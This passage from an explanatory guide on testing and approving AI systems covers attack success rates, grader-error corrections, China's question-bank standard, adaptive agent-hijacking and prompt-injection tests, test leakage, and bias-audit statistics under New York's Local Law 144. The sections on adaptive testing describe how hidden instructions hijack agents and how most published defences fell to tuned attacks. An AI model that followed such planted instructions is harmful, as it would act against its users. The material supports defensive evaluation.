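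Either figure applies only to the attack the testers used. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers regularly broke image-classifier defences published at leading conferences with variants of simple, already-known attacks.

Some defences offer a proof instead. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) distinguishes defences that researchers have only tried against particular attacks from certified ones, which carry a mathematical guarantee within a stated limit. One certified method, randomised smoothing, works like this:

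1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common answer.
3. From the share of copies that gave this answer, work out a cautious lower estimate, p, of how often noisy copies would give it.
4. Calculate the radius within which no change to the input can alter the answer.

The radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. If the copies agree less and p is 0.90, R falls to 0.32. The method works because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the majority label when the majority is large. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test items that the classifier labels correctly and for which R is at least that large.

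Certified accuracy, a guaranteed figure that covers even attacks not yet invented, is usually lower than accuracy measured against a known attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both kinds of result for a classifier that looks for intruders in records of network traffic. In four comparisons, the classifier kept 91.4% to 100% of its correct answers under a known attack, but its certified accuracy was only 59.4% to 81.7%. Part of the gap arises because the first range counts only records the classifier had labelled correctly without an attack. The certified figures are also conservative because the researchers used only 200 noisy copies of each record.

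It covers them only inside the radius, though, and replacing a whole document, as a forger might, is a change far outside it. The idea is also hard to apply to chatbots. A limit on pixel changes roughly matches what a person would overlook, but adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while rewriting the entire sentence may preserve it. People who test language models therefore mostly send attacks and count how many succeed.

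### Counting attacks on a language model

These tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the grader counts as successful. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe it as a standard measure but warn that it applies only to the session in which it was measured, so an auditor who runs the same prompts again may get a different number. They suggest running the test several times and want the prompts to match the system's job, so a tester should ask a banking chatbot about banking.

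The overall success rate of attacks can depend as much on the mix of attacks as on the system tested. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated search that revises its prompts after each reply succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts against each of three models, while fixed templates almost never worked against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. If a tester made 1,000 attempts with such a search and 80 succeeded, the rate would be 8%. Adding 9,000 template messages that all failed would lower the rate to 0.8%, although the system would be just as weak. An authorisation file that gives one overall rate should also give the rate for each kind of attack.

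#### The meaning of zero

When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of samples. This gives the earlier bound of about 1% for 300 clean conversations, and bounds of about 3% for 100 samples and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation requires independent samples, and those in automated attack sets often aren't. Suppose a tester writes 30 prompts and has a program produce ten rewordings of each. If all ten versions of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has closer to 30 samples than 300, and the bound is nearly 10%. Testing 300 ordinary questions in English also can't bound the failure rate in Spanish.

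#### The same attack a hundred times

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an attack that works 1% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Whether an official should worry about a 1% rate therefore depends on how easily someone can keep trying. If the agency suspends an account after three suspicious messages and checks the identity of anyone who opens a new one, few people will make a hundred attempts. Anyone can make that many on an anonymous web page with no message limit. The test configuration should therefore include the limit on attempts, along with the model version and the filters.

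### When the grader is wrong

Nobody can read 10,000 replies by hand at reasonable cost, so testers usually have another language model grade them. This grader can miss a real failure or flag a harmless reply. Let s be the share of real failures it catches, f the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, and t the true attack success rate. Then:

reported rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

and, turned round:

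true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. It estimates both error rates from a sample that people have also graded, and widens the confidence interval to allow for the size of that sample. In one of its examples, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-graded answers, however many the model grades.

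The error rates are easy to get wrong. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked an automated grader on 270 replies. The paper gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, which are 10 and 26 replies out of all 270. The formula needs other denominators. The 26 missed failures come from the roughly 194 replies the experts considered unsafe, and the 10 false alarms from the 76 or so they considered safe, which makes both error rates about 13%. A grader with those error rates would report the following:

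| True attack success rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% |

The paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable for its own data because most of the sampled replies were unsafe. On a well-defended system, the same grader would overstate the rate. If the true success rate were 2%, nearly nine out of ten of the "successes" it reported would be false alarms.

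An agency that sets a pass mark has to allow for the grader's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by putting the highest acceptable true rate through the first formula. With the grader above, an agency willing to accept a true rate of 2% should accept a reported rate of up to 14.5%. But slightly misjudging the grader could make that pass mark far too lenient. If the grader wrongly flagged 11% of harmless replies instead of 13%, a reported rate of 14.5% would mean a true rate of 4.6%, more than twice what the agency would accept. For a system that seldom fails, having people read every flagged reply is probably a better use of money than correcting the total, though it won't find the failures the grader missed.

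#### Graders under attack

The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in the test as in the sample people checked. Attacks can break this assumption, because they often produce garbled or evasive replies unlike the ones developers used to validate the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders' judgements with 6,642 human labels on replies that four open models gave under several kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the graders did little better than chance. Combining several graders did not fix the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer.

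To save money, the researchers had people label only replies that one automated grader had already flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of these 6,642 replies, about 22%, to be harmful. The sample leaves out thousands of plain refusals that any grader would get right, so the accuracy figures understate how well graders do on all replies. The figures are more informative about flagged replies, which are the ones counted in an attack success rate.

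Repeated attempts make a false report of success more likely. When a test counts successes by goal, a single flagged reply counts as a success, and some attacks generate thousands of replies per goal. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They advise counting a success only after several replies for the same goal have been flagged.

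A vendor may offer validation figures from an earlier product, but *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these do not carry over to a new one in general. A grader's error rates can depend on the record it reads of an agent's steps, and two agents may leave very different records. People should grade a random sample of records from the system the agency is about to approve.

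### Approval by question bank in China

China's national approval procedure for generative AI centres on tests of this kind. Since 2023, companies have had to file public generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the services can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the tests since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

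The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern what it calls core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven the rights of other people, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter for sensitive services such as medical information. Providers must build three banks of questions, update them at least monthly, and test the model on random samples:

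| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by automated means | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last bank stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs, so the model can't avoid sensitive topics.

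This rule is unusually specific, so we can calculate how likely a model is to pass. A model that would refuse exactly 95% of all such questions has a slightly better than even chance of passing on a sample of 300. One that would refuse only 93% still passes about 10% of the time, so a provider that keeps drawing new samples will eventually get a pass. One that would refuse 97% passes about 98% of the time.

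The main question bank combines very different harms in one score. It must contain at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk but only 20 for each of the others. In a bank of 2,000, a model could give a bad answer to all 20 privacy questions and lose only one percentage point. The 90% mark is the same for human and automated checks, although a grader that misses many failures makes it easier to reach. Because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, the score measures the model without the filters used in the finished product.

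#### Who runs the test

In China, developers test their own models first. They may hire an outside body to do it, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody had, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer based on the standard's 2024 draft. The regulator then runs its own tests. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, also from Bit Wise, cites 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, who said that companies create test accounts for provincial officials and may retrain a model several times before the regulator is satisfied. A company can't formally fail, but it sometimes spends a long time adjusting the model and trying again.

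Nobody has published what the officials ask. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, said that provincial offices often demand more than the standard requires. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The lawyers' accounts of the newer procedure for generative AI support Sheehan, because a company that can't offer its service until an official is satisfied effectively needs a licence.

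The regulator had accepted filings for 190 services by August 2024 and 988 by 30 June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Its latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October, including 133 from September and October. Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how many applicants the tests held back.

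The question banks test how a model responds to direct questions. As Bit Wise points out, the 2024 draft did not require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer, and the output tests in the final standard still consist of sampled questions. A model could pass them and still answer a question it had refused once a user rephrases it as academic research. The standard deals with malicious input mainly through monitoring after launch. That may be a sensible division, but it means the 90% and 95% figures describe how the model behaves with people who aren't trying to get round the rules.

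### Tests that adapt to the defence

A fixed test sends every system the same prompts. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence and revises the attempts that nearly succeeded. The tester may be a person or a program that uses each reply to choose its next attempt.

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured the difference in a study of agent hijacking. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for instance by reading email or moving files. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something the agent will read while working for its user.

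CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and plants an instruction to do something harmful, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had resisted such attacks better than most models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel service and chat workplace, although the testers had designed them for the office tasks.

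CAISI also repeated its attacks. Across five harmful tasks, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts raised the average to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts would predict almost 100%. That prediction is too high because some attacks worked nearly every time, while others seldom worked however often the testers tried. The formula should therefore be applied to each task separately. The tasks should also be considered separately because the average gives equal weight to sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program.

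#### Published defences, tested again

CAISI tested one model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with methods they had tuned to it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For three of them, the rates under fixed and adaptive attack were:

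| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so an unreliable grader can't explain the rise. Some defences did slightly better. PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, let through 71% of attacks. MELON let through 76% when the attacking program was given no information about how the defence worked, and 95% when it was. A defence that depends on secrecy may therefore look stronger in a test than it will be once its design leaks.

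These rates don't predict how often attacks on a benefits agency would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They accept that filters have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers. An official who expects only such attackers might reasonably buy a filter that an expert can beat, but should not sign a document that gives its failure rate as 2%.

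Newer systems show the same pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven agents that read web pages. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. When the testers could revise an attack and try up to 64 times, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant agent, which ran on Sonnet 5, and on up to 95% against others. Some of the increase may come from the extra attempts alone, because the fixed attacks were limited to one attempt per task. The more resistant agents did much better against the more serious attacks. The Sonnet 5 agent gave a manipulated answer on 41% of tasks in which the attacker wanted one, but took a harmful action, such as changing data in an application, on only 8% of tasks with that aim.

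The value of an adaptive test varies with the defence and the system around it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapting the attacks raised their success rate against a defence called DeAction from 60.9% to 88.3% on one type of agent, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% on another. Adaptation has little room to raise the success rate where fixed attacks already succeed most of the time, so the results that need rechecking are those where fixed attacks rarely succeed.

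#### When the adaptive attack fails

A few defences have withstood adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on Progent, which limits an agent's actions from outside the model, succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. Adapting an attack would not be expected to make it less effective, and the paper cautions that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. It also notes that the figure comes from a single attack on one weak model.

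The evidence is stronger for a filter that inspects replies before they leave the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds in which a program kept revising its attempts to extract protected information. The filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed. The attacks were not a random sample, so the result does not give an upper bound on the leak rate, but it is still impressive because the same program defeated everything else it attacked.

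The strongest of the defences that failed had held for 247 to 277 rounds before they gave way almost completely, so a tester with a budget of 200 rounds would have reported that they worked. When an automated test finds no failures, the file has to show how hard the tester tried, as it does when human testers find none. For the automated test, it should also state whether the same method had broken anything comparable.

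Human attackers are still needed. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the participants in a public competition, taken together, succeeded in all of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another contest, in which participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and each model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. A fixed set of attacks collected from older, weaker models will therefore probably make a newer model look more secure than it is.

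Fixed tests are still useful because they are inexpensive to run and use the same prompts each time. If the attack success rate rises after an update, that is a good sign that the update weakened the system's defences. With an adaptive tester, the rate could also rise because the tester has improved with practice.

### Test questions that leak into training

A fixed test loses its value once the developer has trained the system on it. This can happen without intent to cheat. A developer may collect training text from the web and pick up a published test with it. An engineer may add last year's failed prompts to the training data because they are good examples of what to avoid. Or a team may train ten versions of a model and release the one with the best test score, which fits the model to the test even though none of its questions were in the training data.

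The Chinese standard may let providers test a model on the same questions they used to improve it. Its optional measures include building a bank of risky questions, using the bank to improve the model, and then retesting the model. Improving a model on its known failures is good engineering, but that passage does not require the retest to use different questions. The provider also writes the question bank for the official test.

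Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 20% of new questions on the 31 risks, twice what the standard allows. The provider trains it on half of the 2,000 questions in the bank, and it learns to answer all of those acceptably. A random sample of 1,000 questions will contain about 500 from the training half, with no failures, and about 500 from the other half, with about 100 failures. The model scores about 90% and passes. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this effect if the added questions really differ from the old ones. The regulator's own tests also reduce it, which may be the strongest reason for officials to keep their questions secret.

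Leakage also helps to explain the high rates in the retests of published defences. Developers had trained several of the defences on examples of attacks, then tested them on a standard set of similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues see a high risk of overfitting, where a defence learns the examples without learning to recognise the danger in general. They add that training image classifiers against a fixed collection of attacks failed for the same reason. According to them, classifiers gained meaningful protection only when a program kept producing new attacks against the current version during training, and only against attacks of that type.

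Testers can guard against leakage by holding some questions back, as CAISI did when it developed attacks on one set of tasks and scored them on another. They can also check for leakage afterwards by testing the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If it fails 2% of the old questions and 12% of the new ones, the 2% figure is probably too low. With 200 questions in each group, that is 4 failures against 24, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

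However, secret tests are harder to correct. Other researchers can check a public test for mistakes, as CAISI did when its staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo. With a secret test, a vendor can't easily challenge a bad grade on a question it has never seen. One compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions, keep the scored questions private, and replace any that the vendor has had to see.

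The housing agency reran the same 500 attack messages after the vendor had tightened the filter. It could instead have shown the vendor only 300 of them and kept back the other 200. Suppose the repaired filter then let through 1 of the 300 and 13 of the 200. The overall rate would be 2.8%, which looks like a success, but the rate on the messages the vendor had never seen would be 6.5%, hardly better than the 8% before the repair.

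## Bias audits of systems that decide about people

A bias audit checks whether a system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another in its ordinary decisions. A system can do this even if it resists every attack in a test set. For example, a fraud detector may have learned from old case files in which investigators concentrated on one neighbourhood, or a CV screener may reward a hobby that few women list.

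### What the auditor needs

For each person in the sample, the auditor needs to know what the system decided, which groups the person belongs to and, to compare mistakes between groups, the true answer, such as whether a flagged claimant really committed fraud. True answers are often hard to get, since an employer, for example, never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Recorded answers can also mislead. If investigators looked harder at one group, they will have found more fraud there, and a system that flags that group more often will appear accurate.

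The auditor also needs some access to the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design before training and the finished model. It concludes that auditors must at least be able to query the finished model, because the same training data can produce models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness. Querying also works better on software than on people. An auditor can submit the same thousand applications to a system twice, changing only the first names, whereas human recruiters might notice the test and hide their preferences.

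An auditor can run the tests or check tests that the client ran. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, prefer checking, partly because auditors can't judge their own tests impartially. Most of them work for BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, and they accept that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. In both cases the client usually supplies the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, therefore want regulators to re-examine a small random share of audited systems in full, with the system running. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells audit software.

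### The measures and their formulas

Suppose a system flags people who it predicts have some trait, such as having committed fraud. Each person then falls into one of four categories:

- true positive (TP): flagged, and has the trait
- false positive (FP): flagged, but does not have it
- false negative (FN): not flagged, but has it
- true negative (TN): not flagged, and does not have it

Auditors calculate these measures separately for each group:

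| Measure | Formula | Needs true answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | No |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group | No |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Yes |
| False negative rate | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Yes |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Yes, for flagged people |

Calibration applies to systems that give a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. Scores are calibrated if about 30% of the people who score 30% have the trait, and likewise for every other score. An auditor checks this within each group. For flags, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, meaning that flags are right equally often in each group.

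Now take a fraud detector that checks 1,000 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 100 | 50 |
| People flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 900 = 2.2% | 60 ÷ 950 = 6.3% |
| False negative rate | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 1.0, so an auditor who calculated only this ratio would report no disparity. The false negative rates are also equal. But the system flags innocent people in group B at nearly three times the rate for innocent people in group A, and most of its flags in group B are wrong.

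An agency that investigates only flagged people could still estimate the false positive rates here by assuming that everyone else is innocent. Because fraud is rare, the results, 20 ÷ 920 and 60 ÷ 960, would be almost the same as the true rates. To estimate the false negative rates, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged people, since nobody has checked the people the detector missed. A sample of 200 from group A would contain only four or five fraudsters.

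The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose another detector flags 10% of one group and 5% of the other. The ratio is 0.5, which looks like a large disparity. If the auditor instead counts the people who weren't flagged, the rates are 90% and 95%, and the ratio is 0.95. Being selected is good for a job applicant but bad for a benefits claimant, so the approval file has to specify which outcome was counted.

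### Why the measures conflict

The share of a group that has the trait is its base rate, which is 10% in group A and 5% in group B. Call the base rate p, the precision v and the false negative rate m. In a group of N people, the detector catches N × p × (1 − m) fraudsters. For every correct flag, it makes (1 − v) ÷ v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) innocent people gives:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

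For group A, this is 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 2.2%. For group B, it is 0.053 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 6.3%.

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the detector never flags an innocent person or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016, the same year that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores. If a score is calibrated in both groups, the average score for guilty people and the average score for innocent people can't both be equal across the groups, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. A vendor therefore generally can't provide both calibration and equal error rates.

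Suppose the vendor can improve the detector for group B so that it still catches 40 of the 50 fraudsters but makes fewer wrong flags. The agency could ask for any of these results:

| Measure made equal to group A's | People flagged in group B | Wrong flags | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 100 | 60 | 6.3% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 61 | 21 | 2.2% | 66% |
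| Precision | 50 | 10 | 1.1% | 80% |

The choice of metric should depend on what happens to a person after they are flagged. If a flag stops someone's payments, the false positive rate matters most, because it is an innocent person's risk of losing money. If a flag only sends a file to a caseworker, precision may matter more, because caseworkers need to know how much weight to give a flag. For the invented housing-allowance chatbot, the important error was wrongly rejecting eligible households.

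An official should choose the measure before seeing the results, since a vendor with five measures to pick from can often find one by which the groups look equal. The file should also contain the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group, so that a later reader who disagrees with the choice can calculate another measure.

The theorem does not excuse the gap in the fraud example, though a vendor might cite it to do so. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, group B's lower base rate would have given it a lower false positive rate, 1.1% instead of 6.3%. Innocent people in group B are flagged more often because the detector is much less precise for their group, which the theorem does not require.

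### New York City's Local Law 144

Researchers have studied New York City's Local Law 144 more closely than any other bias audit mandate. It binds private employers and employment agencies, but no official has to approve a tool before they use it. The city council passed the law in 2021, and compliance has been required since July 2023. Employers and agencies may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

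The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. This is more precise than OMB's "principal basis", but it leaves a gap. A score that counts for 40% of a decision is covered if two other criteria count for 30% each, but a score that counts equally with two other criteria isn't.

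For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead of a selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The data must come from real use of the tool, by the employer or others. If there is too little of this data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must explain how the test data was produced.

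The city's audit requirement sets no minimum impact ratio. Recruiters often apply the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. But an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's requirement, although it may face a claim under another law.

#### The case for the impact ratio

The department describes its calculations as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Employers and their lawyers were therefore already familiar with the impact ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino criticise the law but find the choice of this ratio understandable, because an employer can calculate it while the tool is in use, without knowing which decisions were correct.

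In hiring, error rates may be a worse alternative to impact ratios than they seem. To calculate error rates, an auditor would need to know which applicants were good, and the usual evidence is managers' ratings of the people they hired. Those ratings leave out everyone the employer rejected and reflect any prejudices the managers have. Impact ratios avoid both problems and are cheap to calculate, and journalists can check the arithmetic from the published counts.

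The impact ratio can't distinguish a good tool from a useless one. A program that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios near 1 in a large sample, while a low ratio might reflect a real difference in applicants' qualifications. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also point out that the ratio covers only one step in hiring. An advertisement may already have discouraged some people from applying, and an interviewer may later reject most of those the tool selected. The ratio is an inexpensive way for an auditor to decide where to look, but a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that a tool is fair.

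#### Scores and the median

The scoring rate has a more technical weakness. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) at Holistic AI, a London company, show in *Local Law 144* that two groups can be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of getting the job. In one of their examples, both groups' scores follow a bell curve centred on 50, but one group's are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviations are 8 and 12. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only people who score above 62, it will interview 6.7% of the first group and 15.9% of the second, a ratio of 0.42.

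Filippi and colleagues also tested the measure on real scores for 77,460 candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models and passed every candidate who scored above 50 out of 100. For each model, the researchers compared impact ratios at this cut-off with ratios at the median, once for gender and once for ethnicity. In 4 of the 20 comparisons, the two methods disagreed about whether some group's ratio fell below 0.8. In three of these, a ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.75 at the real cut-off and 0.85 at the median. In the fourth case, a ratio was below 0.8 only at the median.

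Filippi and colleagues suggest calculating the impact ratio at the employer's actual cut-off if it is known. If the cut-off isn't fixed, they suggest averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. A government agency usually knows its cut-off, because someone has to decide how many cases staff can investigate, so it has little reason to copy New York's use of the median.

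#### Who has to prove what

New York's rule refers to a "statistically significant bias audit" but doesn't define it, and Cen and Alur explain why this is a problem. An auditor uses a statistical test to check whether the data are strong enough to reject a presumption. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair, a fair tool should rarely produce a significant result, however much data the employer supplies. An employer would also benefit from supplying as little data as possible, because a small sample will seldom prove a tool unfair.

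Suppose a tool selects 25 of 50 people in one group and 22 of 50 in another, so the impact ratio is 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.34. The tool passes if the auditor presumes that the true ratio is at least 0.8, but fails if the vendor has to prove it. With 2,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.82 to 0.94, and the tool passes either way. The larger sample also shows a real but modest disparity.

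An agency buying a system can put the burden of proof on the vendor by requiring the lower end of the interval to be above a chosen figure. This gives the vendor a reason to provide more data. But a small vendor with a fair product may not have enough customers to prove it.

### Small groups and combined categories

An auditor who considers sex and race separately can miss a disparity that appears when the two are combined. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women. It selects half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and for race are all 1.0. In the combined categories, however, Black women and white men each have an impact ratio of 0.67.

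But each additional division makes the groups smaller. In an example in New York's rule, 17 of an employer's 2,571 applicants are Native American women. The tool selects seven of them, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79, just under four-fifths. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 22% to 64%, so the data are consistent with either a serious disparity or none.

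Small groups can also distort other groups' results, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Another of the rule's examples includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median. If the fourth had too, their scoring rate would have been 100%, and the impact ratio for white men would have fallen from 0.47 to about 0.35.

More categories also mean more false alarms. The rule's examples have 14 combined categories. If an auditor compared the other 13 with the highest one, using independent tests that each had a 5% false alarm rate, a fair tool would have a 49% chance of failing at least one test.

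New York lets auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. They must justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to remove this exception because it can hide the groups most at risk. It could affect the city's more than 230,000 people of two or more races, because the men and the women are counted as separate categories and each falls just below 2%.

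A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small. The four men in the rule's example make up 2.4% of a sample of 168, so the auditor has to include them. Even if the tool were fair and each man had an even chance of scoring above the median, there would be a 31% chance that at most one of them did. In the data that Filippi and colleagues used, an auditor could have left out a group of 1,500 people, which is plenty for a useful estimate. A minimum number of people would be a better rule. For smaller groups, an agency can combine several years of data or write test cases, as the housing agency did, and it should publish the interval beside the ratio.

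### Missing group labels

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and many agencies never ask. New York requires the auditor to report how many people the calculations leave out for this reason. In the rule's example, the calculations cover 2,571 applicants and leave out 250 whose sex or race was unknown, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed.

A gap of this size can change the result. In that example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Suppose that 100 of the 250 unlabelled people were Black and the tool selected 20 of those 100. It would then have selected 190 of 490 Black applicants, and the ratio would drop to 0.75. An auditor can do this calculation with pessimistic assumptions and report the range of possible ratios.

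Some auditors try to fill the gap by guessing people's race from their names and addresses. According to Cen and Alur, Local Law 144 doesn't allow auditors to use inferred labels, though the rule's section on data doesn't mention the practice. Wrong guesses usually make a disparity look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 20% of the guesses in each are wrong at random, a real disparity of ten percentage points will appear as six. But the mistakes may not be random. The tool may also treat people whose names don't match the expected pattern for their group differently from others in that group.

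An agency could instead ask a sample of claimants for the information and let only the auditor see the answers, not the staff who decide their cases. This costs more and some people will refuse, but the agency can compare those who answered with those who did not.

### Disparity and unlawful discrimination

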